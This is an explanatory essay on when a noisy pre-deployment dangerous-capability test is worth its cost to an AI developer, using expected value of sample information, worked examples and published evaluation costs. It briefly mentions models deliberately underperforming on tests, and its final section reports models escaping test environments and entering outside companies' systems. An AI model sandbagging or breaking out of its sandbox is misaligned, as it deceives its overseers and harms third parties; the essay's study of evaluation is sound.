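# When a noisy pre-deployment capability evaluation is worth its cost to an AI developer

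## The release decision and the value of a test

A pre-deployment capability evaluation is a test that a developer or an outside body runs on an AI model before its release to find out whether it has a given capability. The capabilities tested are mostly dangerous ones, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone design a biological weapon. These abilities emerge in training rather than being programmed individually, and a developer often learns what a model can do only by testing it, as Barnett and Thiergart point out in *Declare and Justify* (2024).

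Barnett and Thiergart break the usual procedure into four steps. First, the evaluators list the ways in which the system could cause harm. Second, they design proxy tasks that require the same skills, such as a staged break-in on a practice network. Third, they try to get the model to perform those tasks. Fourth, if the model succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as withholding the model or pausing its training until it has dealt with the risk. If the model fails, the developer infers that it probably lacks the capability and that release is safe. This last inference is important because the developer relies on it to release the product.

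Developers run many of these tests themselves. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), every major laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deploying a new model. Some developers have also committed in advance to pause training, tighten security or take another specified step if a model crosses a stated capability threshold. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, called these "if-then commitments" in a 2025 call for research proposals. Governments test models too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) draws on three years of such work in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). But its access is not guaranteed. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models.

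For example, in August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced American models, weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

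These tests take money, staff and time, so someone has to judge when one is worth running. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) describe weighing an evaluation's informational value against its burden as an open challenge. Decision analysis can do this when the evaluation informs a single, well-defined choice, and the choice to release a model or hold it back can at least be written as one.

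### The release decision as a tree

Decision analysts draw a problem like this as a tree. The decision-maker picks the branch at a choice node, and chance determines it at a chance node, where each branch has a probability. Every path ends in a payoff.

Without a test, the decision tree starts with the developer's choice to withhold the model, with a payoff set at zero, or release it, which leads to a chance node. After release, the developer loses L, the release loss, if the model is dangerous (probability p), and gains B, the release gain, if it is safe (probability 1 − p). "Dangerous" here means only that the model has the capability in question, whatever a test shows. The prior, p, is the developer's judgement before any test, based on earlier models, training data and whatever else it knows.

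The analyst solves the tree by working backwards from the payoffs. At a chance node, take the average of the payoffs, each weighted by its probability. At a choice node, keep the branch with the higher value and strike out the rest. Release is then worth

(1 − p)B − pL,

and it beats withholding as long as p is below B/(B + L). This figure is the release threshold. It depends only on the ratio between loss and gain, so a developer can work it out without knowing anything about the model (with an illustrative gain of $100 million and loss of $900 million, it is 10 per cent).

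Testing adds a chance node before the release decision. The test either flags the model or returns a clean result, and the developer sees which before deciding. The test's value comes entirely from letting the developer release the model after one result and withhold it after the other.

### From error rates to a revised probability

Two numbers describe an imperfect test of this sort. Its sensitivity, s, is the probability that it flags a dangerous model. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that it flags a safe one. Both are conditional on whether the model is dangerous, which the developer does not know. The developer wants the probability that the model is dangerous given the test result.

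Bayes' rule turns them round. In words: of all the cases in which a flag could come up, count the share in which the model is dangerous. In symbols:

P(dangerous | flag) = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

P(dangerous | clean) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The same rule is easier to remember in terms of odds. The odds of danger after the test are the prior odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the result is from a dangerous model as from a safe one. This ratio is s/f for a flag and (1 − s)/(1 − f) for a clean result. If s and f are equal, both ratios are one and the test doesn't change the odds.

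One result of a test can be much stronger evidence than the other. Mougan and colleagues discuss HonestCyberEval, a cheap test that shows a model the stretch of code containing a planted vulnerability and checks whether the model can find and exploit it. A model that fails with that much help is unlikely to manage the real task. Success is much weaker evidence, because real attackers get no such pointer. In the terms above, the test has high sensitivity and a high false-alarm rate, so a clean result lowers the odds of danger sharply and a flag raises them only a little.

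### What a test is worth

The expected value of sample information, or EVSI, is the expected payoff of deciding after the test minus the expected payoff of deciding now. To compute it, take each possible result, revise the probability of danger, pick the better action, and average the payoffs using the probability of each result. Then subtract what the developer would expect without the test. For a developer that would otherwise release, the whole calculation collapses to

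EVSI = psL − (1 − p)fB,

or zero if that is negative. The term psL is the loss avoided on dangerous models that the test catches, and (1 − p)fB is the gain thrown away on safe models that it flags by mistake. A developer that would otherwise withhold has the mirror image, (1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − s)L, again with a floor at zero: the test recovers gains on safe models that it clears, at the price of releasing the dangerous ones that it misses.

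The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the same difference for a test that never errs. It equals the smaller of pL and (1 − p)B, and no test can be worth more. It is a useful first check because a developer can calculate it without knowing a proposed evaluation's error rates, and can turn down the evaluation if it costs more than the EVPI.

A test has zero value for the release decision whenever the developer would take the same action after either result. This can be true even of a fairly accurate test if the prior is far enough from the release threshold. Similarly, *From More to Better* (2026) proposes that every evaluation should have a clear role in decision-making, and *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) attributes all of evaluation's value to the repairs that depend on it. An evaluation's role need not be to block a launch. *From More to Better* gives the example of a debugging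 test that helps developers fix a weakness in a coding agent. Such a test may well be worth its cost, but its value comes from a different decision from the one in this tree.

EVSI leaves out the cost of the test. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, subtract that cost to get the "expected net benefit of sampling". For a release decision, the natural name for this is net value, and the cost has to include delay.

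### Where the idea comes from

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the method in 1961. They called it preposterior analysis because the analyst works through the posterior probabilities (those revised after a result) before any result exists. Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" followed in 1966. In that tradition, the value of information is the most a decision-maker would pay to learn an uncertain fact before choosing.

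The method spread slowly for some time. Parsons, Niu and Bao (2020) attribute this to the difficulty of the computation in *Evaluating the relative contribution of data sources in a Bayesian analysis*. With many unknown quantities and many possible datasets, the analyst must average over results that each require a new statistical analysis. But a test with two results on a model with two possible states needs only the arithmetic above.

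Medicine became the main field to apply EVSI. A regulator deciding whether to approve a drug, or a health service deciding whether to fund a treatment, can act on the existing trials or wait for another one, and EVSI estimates how much the new trial's data would be worth. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence* weighs the value of a further trial against its budget and the delay it would cause in making and carrying out recommendations. *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* compares 24 simulated designs for one trial of a weight-maintenance programme, which vary in sample size, length of follow-up and the patients they admit. Earlier studies of this kind found that bigger trials are worth more, often with diminishing returns.

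Screening for rare diseases is perhaps the closest analogue to a dangerous-capability test. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a screening programme as a small burden on everyone that greatly benefits the few people whose disease it finds. The history of drug approval is a less comfortable parallel. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes that early approvals treated the absence of adverse events in small trials as evidence of safety, until thalidomide and other failures led to demands for larger, pre-registered trials. It concludes that AI safety evaluation methods are at an earlier stage than that.

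### Why free information cannot hurt, and when it can

EVSI is never negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the result. A developer that would have released without the test can still release after either result, which leaves its expected payoff unchanged. Picking the best action for each result separately can only match or improve on that. The statistician I. J. Good gave the standard proof in 1967, though Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare the decision-maker to a government that may set a separate tax regime in every state. By its own measure of total income, the government can do no worse than with one regime for the whole country, because it can still choose the same regime for every state.

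David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments leads to the same conclusion. A test that returns the same result whatever the model is like is the least informative possible and has zero value, so no other test can be worth less. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, also showed that when there are only two states of the world, experiments can be compared by their two kinds of error alone. So if one test catches at least as many dangerous models as another and raises no more false alarms, it is worth at least as much to every developer, whatever its prior and payoffs. If it catches more but also raises more false alarms, the ranking can depend on the developer's prior and payoffs.

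All of this holds in expectation. A particular clean result can still mislead and leave the developer worse off than if it had never looked. The theorem also has conditions, which Ahmed and Salow lay out:

- The information is free in money, time and opportunity.
- Making the observation does not affect any event on which the success of the decision depends.
- The decision-maker maximises expected utility and revises probabilities by Bayes' rule.
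- The decision-maker learns exactly which of several non-overlapping results occurred.

Ahmed and Salow challenge the last, seemingly harmless condition with the example of a clock. The clock has one hand and sixty unmarked positions, and an observer can read it only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and two of those three are even. A glance therefore makes "even" look likely when the number is odd, and "odd" look likely when it is even. Anyone who would bet on odd or even after a glance does better not to look. This problem doesn't arise for a test that returns either a flag or a clean result, but it might for a reviewer's general impression of a long transcript.

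Their other counterexample concerns attitudes to risk. Many people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, but also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. This pair of preferences violates expected utility theory. Partial information about the draw can lead people who hold them to reverse a choice they now favour, so it can make sense for them to refuse the information. The dollar version of EVSI needs a stronger assumption than the theorem does, because it treats the decision-maker as risk-neutral, so a loss nine times as large counts as exactly nine times as bad.

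Ahmed and Salow end with a weaker principle that survives both counterexamples, which is that one should make one's action depend on the true answer to a question whenever one can do so for free. This version may be more useful for release decisions because it emphasizes the link between result and action, which running a test does not by itself create.

### What the price takes for granted

The formulas for EVSI depend on five assumptions about the test, the model and the developer, each of which can fail in practice.

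1. *The error rates are known.* The calculation takes s and f as plain numbers. If the developer can give only a range, even the theorem is in doubt: Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it does not carry over to imprecise probabilities under the plausible existing theories of how to decide with them.

2. *The result does not depend on the tester's effort.* Evaluators have to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, fine-tuning or computing budget, a process known as elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart warn that weak elicitation produces false negatives, so s partly measures how hard somebody tried.

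3. *The test does not affect the system, and the system stays the same afterwards.* A model that deliberately underperforms when tested breaks the first half of this assumption. Better tools or further training after release break the second.

4. *There are two possible actions.* Developers can also add safeguards, or release to a few users before the rest.

5. *One party bears all the gains and losses.* B and L sit in the same account in the formula. If the release gain goes to the developer and much of the release loss falls on other people, the developer's own L is too small. Its release threshold is then too high, and the price it would put on a test can differ widely from what the test is worth to everyone affected.

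## A worked case: pricing a two-week dangerous-capability test

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it has a dangerous capability. The developer can release the model today or spend two weeks testing it first. The test flags four dangerous models out of five, but also flags one safe model in ten. The figures below are illustrative, and all amounts are in millions of dollars.

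| Quantity | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Prior (p) | 0.05 |
| Release gain (B) | 100 |
| Release loss (L) | 900 |
| Sensitivity (s) | 0.8 |
| False-alarm rate (f) | 0.1 |
| Cost of running the test | 1 |
| Cost of delay | 1.5 a day for 14 days |

### Releasing without the test

The release threshold is 100/(100 + 900), or 0.10. The prior is 0.05, so without a test the developer would release, with an expected payoff of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 50.

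Other fields use the same rule. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing*, approve a production process if its probability of falling short is no higher than the cost of a wrong rejection divided by the combined cost of both errors. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, derive a more general version in which each of the four outcomes has its own payoff. Only the difference in payoff between the right and wrong actions in each state matters, so the rule still works when the payoff of withholding isn't zero. If withholding cost the developer 20 whether or not the model was dangerous, B would become 120, L would become 880, and the threshold would rise to 0.12.

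A test that never erred would let the developer keep the whole gain on safe models and avoid every loss. The developer could then expect 0.95 × 100 = 95, 45 more than from releasing now, so the EVPI is 45.

### Deciding after the result

Of 1,000 models like this one, 50 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 40 of them and miss 10. It would also flag 95 of the 950 safe models and clear the other 855.

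That makes 135 flags, so the probability of a flag is 0.135. Only 40 of the flagged models are dangerous, a share of 0.296. Most flags are false alarms, but the developer should still withhold a flagged model because 0.296 is well above the threshold of 0.10. Releasing it would lose about 196 on average.

Of the 865 models with a clean result, 10 are dangerous, or about 1.2 per cent. Releasing a model with a clean result is worth about 88.4 on average. The expected payoff of deciding after the test is therefore 0.865 × 88.4 + 0.135 × 0, or 76.5. Subtracting the expected payoff of 50 without the test gives an EVSI of 26.5, which is 59 per cent of EVPI.

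All of this value comes from the flags. A clean result may reassure the developer, but it doesn't change the decision, because the developer would have released the model anyway. The value of 26.5 is the 13.5 per cent chance of a flag multiplied by the 196 the developer saves by acting on it.

### Deriving the two formulas

A developer that acts on the result releases the safe models that the test clears and the dangerous ones that it misses. Its expected payoff is

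(1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − s)L.

The amount to subtract depends on what the developer would have done without the test. If release is the better choice on the prior alone, it is worth (1 − p)B − pL. Subtracting this leaves psL − (1 − p)fB, which is 36 − 9.5 = 26.5 in the base case. If withholding is the better choice, it is worth nothing, so the expression above is already the EVSI. If either calculation gives a negative number, the test is worth zero.

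The formulas also show which improvements to a test are worth paying for. In the base case, each percentage point of added sensitivity raises EVSI by 0.45, and each point cut from the false-alarm rate raises it by 0.95. Reducing false alarms is worth about twice as much per point because safe models are much more common than dangerous ones. With a larger loss or a higher prior, added sensitivity can be worth more.

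A single number for sensitivity is a simplification. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, measure danger on a scale rather than as present or absent. In their model, the chance of detecting that a system has crossed a given line depends on how far past the line it is and how sensitive the tests are between those two points. If the tests are equally sensitive across that range, tests that detect one system 80 per cent of the time detect a system half as far past the line only 55 per cent of the time. In the base case, a sensitivity of 0.55 would cut EVSI from 26.5 to about 15.

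### The range of priors in which the test has value

Holding everything else fixed and changing the prior gives these illustrative values:

| Prior | Choice without the test | EVPI | EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Release | 9 | 0 |
| 0.02 | Release | 18 | 4.6 |
| 0.05 | Release | 45 | 26.5 |
| 0.10 | Either | 90 | 63 |
| 0.20 | Withhold | 80 | 36 |
| 0.30 | Withhold | 70 | 9 |
| 0.40 | Withhold | 60 | 0 |

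EVSI peaks at 63 when the prior equals the release threshold. This is where the developer is least sure what to do, so information helps it most. Setting each formula to zero gives the two ends of the range:

lower limit = fB / (fB + sL) = 10/730 ≈ 0.014

upper limit = (1 − f)B / [(1 − f)B + (1 − s)L] = 90/270 ≈ 0.33

Outside these limits, neither result would change the decision. With a prior of 0.01, a flag raises the probability of danger only to about 0.075, still below the 0.10 threshold, so the developer releases anyway. With a prior of 0.40, a clean result lowers it only to about 0.13, so the developer withholds anyway.

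An accurate test can be worthless if even a flag wouldn't change the developer's decision. If a test is right 99 times in 100 on both dangerous and safe models, and the prior probability of danger is one in a thousand, a flag raises that probability to about 9 per cent. A developer with a threshold of 10 per cent should still release the model.

Pauker and Kassirer worked out the two limits for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give examples for patients with HIV who may have tuberculosis. For a stable hospital patient, a rapid molecular test is useful if the probability of tuberculosis is between 8.2 and 97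 per cent. For an unstable patient, the range for the same test is 0.08 to 23 per cent, because an untreated infection is much more dangerous to that patient and doctors should therefore treat at a far lower probability.

A developer can do a similar check before running an AI evaluation by asking what it would believe after each possible result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed forecasters about a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. They asked the forecasters to estimate the risk of a large human-caused outbreak given various results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent if 5 per cent of the novices with access to models succeeded, and 1.3 per cent if half did. For an official who updated as the median forecaster did, the trial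 could change the decision if they would act at a risk of 0.5 per cent, but not if they would act only at 2 per cent.

### When the loss is very large

Higher stakes make the test more valuable only up to a point. In the base case, EVSI rises with the release loss, L, until L reaches 1,900, where the test is worth 66.5. Beyond that, the developer would withhold the model if there were no test, so the test is useful only if a clean result can justify release. As L grows further, the expected loss from releasing dangerous models that the test misses also grows, and EVSI falls until it reaches zero at an L of 8,550.

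If L is 10,000 and the other illustrative figures stay the same, the release threshold drops to 100/10,100, or about 0.0099. Releasing now would have an expected payoff of −405, so the developer withholds. EVPI is 95, more than twice its value in the base case, because a perfect test would let the developer release every safe model.

The imperfect test, however, is worth nothing, because the developer does better to withhold the model whatever the result. A clean result leaves a 0.0116 probability of danger, slightly above the new threshold. A developer who followed the test would earn 85.5 on the safe models it clears and lose 100 on the dangerous ones it misses.

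*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* expresses the same requirement as a limit on the likelihood ratio of a clean result. The ratio must be no higher than 1 divided by the product of the prior odds and the loss ratio, which is the loss from an unsafe release divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. Here the prior odds are 1 to 19 and the loss ratio, if we take it to be L/B, is 100, so the limit is 0.19. A clean result on this test has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, which is slightly above the limit.

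At the same false-alarm rate, a test with a sensitivity above about 0.83 would have a positive EVSI, and one with a sensitivity of 0.9 would have an EVSI of 35.5. The developer may not need a new test, though, because many tests produce a score and the evaluator chooses the cut-off above which it counts as a flag. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the standard medical thresholds ignore this choice and therefore recommend too little testing. Suppose a lower cut-off raised sensitivity to 0.95 and the false-alarm rate to 0.3. The test would then flag three times as many safe models, but its EVSI would rise from zero to 41.5. So before rejecting a test as worthless, the developer should check whether a different cut-off would make it useful. It could also consider releasing the model with added safeguards.

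### Subtracting the cost

In the original base case, with L at 900, the test costs 1 to run and delays release by 14 days. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) defines the expected cost of delayed action as the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action later, given the same evidence. If each day of delay costs 1.5, waiting two weeks and then releasing would cost 21.

The delay costs the developer money only if it releases the model, since a withheld model earns nothing regardless of when the developer decides. The probability of a clean result is 0.865, so the expected cost of delay is 0.865 × 21, or about 18.2. Adding the running cost gives about 19.2. The net value of the test is 26.5 − 19.2, or about 7.3.

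The test is therefore worth running, but only narrowly, and nearly all of its cost is delay. Each extra day reduces the net benefit by about 1.3, and the test breaks even at about 19.7 days. A developer that budgeted only for staff and computing would count a cost of 1 and conclude that the test was well worth running at almost any length.

The flat daily charge for delay is a simplification, though *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) also uses a constant rate in its model of AI release, with a separate term for harm that builds up before release. In medicine, *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* (2021) also accounts for delay, by subtracting the health benefits that patients forgo if a regulator withholds approval while a trial continues.

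Costs also narrow the range of priors in which the test is worth running, from 0.014 to 0.33 before costs to about 0.040 to 0.27 after them. De Rooij and colleagues make the same point about expensive or harmful medical tests, and note that it matters most for patients whose probability of disease is barely above the testing threshold. The base-case prior of 0.05 is not far above the new lower limit. A developer that put the prior at 0.035 should release the model without this test.

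The developer can reject at once any test that costs more than EVPI, which is 45 in the base case. With the same running cost and daily charge, even a perfect test would lose money if it took more than about 31 days. Fletcher and Stevenson use the same comparison with EVPI to decide when a searcher should stop reading documents.

Passing this check does not justify a test, because EVPI is only an upper bound on a test's value. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, proposes that companies fund a pilot of an AI system only if that pilot's EVSI covers its cost or they can state a separate reason for running it. In the very-large-loss case, EVPI is 95, well above the test's cost of 19, but the test's EVSI is zero.

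The test's value also depends on whether the developer acts on a flag. Heath (2021), in *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation*, points out that standard EVSI assumes doctors adopt a study's recommendations immediately and completely, when in practice they are often slow to do so. A developer under commercial pressure might likewise release a flagged model. In the base case, the test is not worth its cost if there is more than a one-in-four chance that management will overrule a flag.

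### What if nobody knows p or L?

These inputs are guesses, because nobody has a record of a thousand similar models to count and the worst losses have never happened. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters, who gave a median probability of 0.3 per cent for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. A calculation that starts from numbers like these can seem more precise than it is.

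Companies partly avoid the problem by setting capability thresholds in advance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. But a release decision still implies a range for the loss, L, and writing down an estimate lets other people dispute it. With the base-case figures for everything except L, a developer that would release at a prior of 0.05 and withhold after a flag is acting as if L were between about 240 and 1,900.

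Doing the calculation may also improve the decision. de Rooij and colleagues review studies in which doctors said they would start treating tuberculosis when its probability reached 20 to 50 per cent. Calculated thresholds were mostly around 2 to 3 per cent, and were similar whether the researchers used the doctors' own estimates of the harms or figures from the literature. The doctors seem to have had reasonable inputs but combined them differently. The calculation could still be wrong, because doctors may give extra weight to harm they cause themselves, which the standard formula leaves out. But the studies show that intuition can differ from the formula by a factor of ten, and the reason for such a large difference should be investigated.

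The better reply to the objection is that a developer often needs to know only which disagreements about p and L would change its choice, not their precise values. Suppose one adviser puts the release loss, L, at 1,000 and another puts it at 6,000, and both accept the rest of the base case. Without a test, the first would release the model and the second would withhold it. But both should pay for the test, then release after a clean result and withhold after a flag. Advisers who put the loss at 600 and 800 are much closer together but disagree about whether to test, because the test covers its cost only if L is between about 720 and 6,600.

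The same check works for the prior. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) recommends calculating the value of information for every probability the evidence allows, then comparing the lowest and highest values with a decision threshold such as the cost of the study. If the evidence allows any prior from 0.05 to 0.25, the net value of the base-case test ranges from about 6 to 45. The whole range is positive, so the developer should buy the test even without knowing whether it would otherwise release the model. If the evidence also allows a prior of 0.02, the lowest net value is negative, and the choice depends on which prior the developer adopts.

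Iskandar distinguishes this range from the test's value to someone who follows a particular rule for acting under uncertainty. A cautious developer might judge each action by its worst expected payoff across priors from 0.05 to 0.25. Without the test, it would withhold the model, and the test would be worth 22.5 to it before costs.

For the most serious harms, the estimates can be too uncertain to settle whether the test is worth running. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models gained certain capabilities. If such an epidemic did $1 trillion in damage, the extra 1.2 percentage points would add an expected loss of $12 billion a year. The illustrative test is worthless if all of that loss is attributed to a single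 model (L = 12,000), but worth running if half of it is (L = 6,000). This calculation is very rough, but it shows that the decision can depend on how much of the added risk would exist anyway because of other models, which the developer could investigate.

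## What an evaluation costs: runs, delay and tests that do harm

The base case assumes illustrative costs of $1 million for running the test and $1.5 million for each day of delay. Published costs suggest that $1 million is a high estimate for an automated test, while the cost of delay depends heavily on how the developer schedules its work. The base case leaves out the harm a model can do to outsiders during testing, a problem several developers ran into in 2026.

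### What the runs cost

The most detailed public accounts of evaluation costs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a shared system for testing AI agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Their 21,730 runs, each a single attempt at one task, cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 a run.

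The average hides a very wide range. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the cost of putting one model or agent through a whole benchmark once:

| Benchmark | Task | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handling airline customers' requests | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing 50 faults in real software | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answering questions that need web research | $7.80 to $2,829 |
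| MLE-bench | Entering 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 machine-learning papers | about $9,500 |

Evaluation costs vary partly because models' prices differ. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per word of input as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Costs also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it. In a $22,000 comparison by Exgentic, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on the agent set-up.

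Spending more on a test doesn't reliably produce better performance. On one web-navigation benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to test completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while one that cost $171 completed 42 per cent. This is a problem for dangerous-capability tests, because the evaluator wants to see the best the model can do but doesn't know in advance which scaffold will achieve it. The evaluator may have to pay to test several, and a larger token budget for each attempt adds to the cost.

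One run is a poor measure of an agent's reliability, because an agent that succeeds on 60 per cent of tasks in a single run may succeed on only 25 per cent of them eight times in a row. Eight runs would raise HAL's total cost from $40,000 to roughly $320,000, and that of a PaperBench evaluation from $9,500 to about $76,000. Evaluators of older question-and-answer benchmarks could cut computing by a factor of 100 or more and still rank the models in nearly the same order. With agents, the best general method cuts it by a factor of 2 to 3.5, though stopping a series of runs early can save more in some cases.

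Some of the money also goes on runs whose results can't be used. Kapoor and colleagues paid for one scaffold's runs, then had to discard the results because test data had leaked into the scaffold. On two of the HAL benchmarks, faults in the test environment affected roughly 40 per cent of runs. An evaluator who overlooks such a fault may conclude that a model lacks a capability when the fault prevented a fair test.

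Grading a test can cost more than running it. PaperBench's $9,500 includes about $8,000 for the agent and $1,320 for a cheap model to grade its work. With a stronger model as the grader, the grading alone would cost about $16,600.

Evaluations that need people's time cost even more. RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks, costs between $140 and $840 in computing for a single pass. Its human comparison took 71 attempts by experts, each lasting up to eight hours. At an illustrative $150 an hour, that is as much as $85,000 in experts' time. Human uplift trials, which compare people who have access to a model with people who don't, also require people's time, plus laboratory space and supervision if the subject is biology. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw out harmful behaviour by hand, would cost $120,000 for ten specialists working for two weeks at the same rate.

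The cost of evaluating new models may rise. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but that the price of running the newest models rises by a factor of 3 to 18, because they are larger and reason at greater length. If the second trend continued, a suite that cost $40,000 to run on one year's frontier models would cost $120,000 to $720,000 on the next year's. Cottier's *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* suggests that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities may cost on the order of millions of dollars a year.

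HAL leaves out cybersecurity. A developer testing for a dangerous capability such as hacking must also pay for a secure environment and for specialists to design the tasks. The base case's $1 million is more than enough to cover both.

### What delay costs

A developer that holds back a finished model for two weeks still sells its existing ones, so the delay costs it only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in, minus the cost of serving the extra users. The lost revenue includes what it would have earned from customers who leave for a rival during the wait.

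An illustrative developer has revenue of $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day. Its new model would raise revenue by 5 per cent, and serving the extra demand would use up 45 per cent of the increase. Each day of delay therefore costs $1.5 million, as in the base case. If the developer counted its whole revenue as the cost of delay, a single day would seem to cost more than the $45 million that even perfect information is worth, and the developer would turn down every test that delayed a release.

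The loss from delay also depends on when the next model is released. If that date is fixed, each day of delay takes a day off this model's time on sale. If the next release moves back too, the developer earns much of the money later instead of losing it. The daily loss should also be consistent with the estimated gain from release. At $1.5 million a day, a gain of $100 million amounts to about 67 days on sale before a successor or a rival replaces the model, so a developer that expects a longer run should estimate a larger gain.

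Developers sometimes accept delay. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking steps such as slowing the release of some models, pausing some training, or giving selected partners access first.

A developer can shorten the delay by making many runs at once. Kapoor and colleagues spread theirs over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the time from weeks to hours. In the base case, finishing a week earlier saves about $9.1 million in expected delay, more than 200 times what all of HAL's runs cost. A developer should therefore pay for almost any amount of extra computing that brings the result forward by days. But the test can't finish before its longest run does, someone then has to read the results, and a laboratory trial with human participants can't be completed in hours.

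A test adds no delay cost if other work would hold up the release for at least as long. Suppose the developer needs ten more days to write documentation and prepare its servers, and starts the two-week test on the same day. The test then delays the release by only four days, and its net value in the base case rises from about 7.3 to 20.3. If the other work takes the full two weeks, the net value is 25.5, because the only remaining cost is running the test. A test that takes longer than the break-even point of 19.7 days would lose money if it delayed the release for its full length, but it could be well worth running alongside three weeks of other work.

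Testing a model before training ends works only if the version tested is close enough to the one the developer releases. Starting earlier saves more time but leaves more training to come, which may change the result. The developer also needs spare staff and computing power, since taking engineers off the release to run the test delays the release anyway.

### When the test itself does harm

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. A later search found a fourth incident. Anthropic had told the models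 that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the environment had left a connection open.

Other developers had similar problems. Meta said in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traced the incident to a configuration error. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. According to a report quoted by Willison (2026), the testing company Irregular ran that test and was also involved in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. When several developers use the same supplier, one weakness in its procedures can affect all of them.

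In Anthropic's first review, 6 of the 141,006 runs had entered outside systems, or about one in 23,500. Developers make many runs, and at that rate a programme with as many as HAL's would expect about one such entry. The rate is only a rough guide because four of the six runs were repeats of the same exercise, and a well-sealed environment should produce far fewer entries.

Expected harm belongs on the cost side of the calculation:

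net value = EVSI − running cost − expected cost of delay − expected harm from the test.

The last term is the probability of an incident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Before counting any harm, the base-case test has a net value of about $7.3 million. The test therefore stops being worth running once the loss from an incident exceeds $730 million if the chance of an incident is 1 per cent, or $73 million if the chance is 10 per cent. That chance probably rises with the prior probability that the model has the dangerous capability, because a model that has it is more able to cause damage during the test.

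Outsiders who never agreed to take part bear much of this loss, and they may not know about it. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. A developer that counts only complaints will therefore underestimate the loss.

An incident also creates work for the developer. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. According to its September assessment, it later searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an outside evaluator, initially lasting eight weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Because of such a pause, an accident in testing one model may delay the release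 of another.

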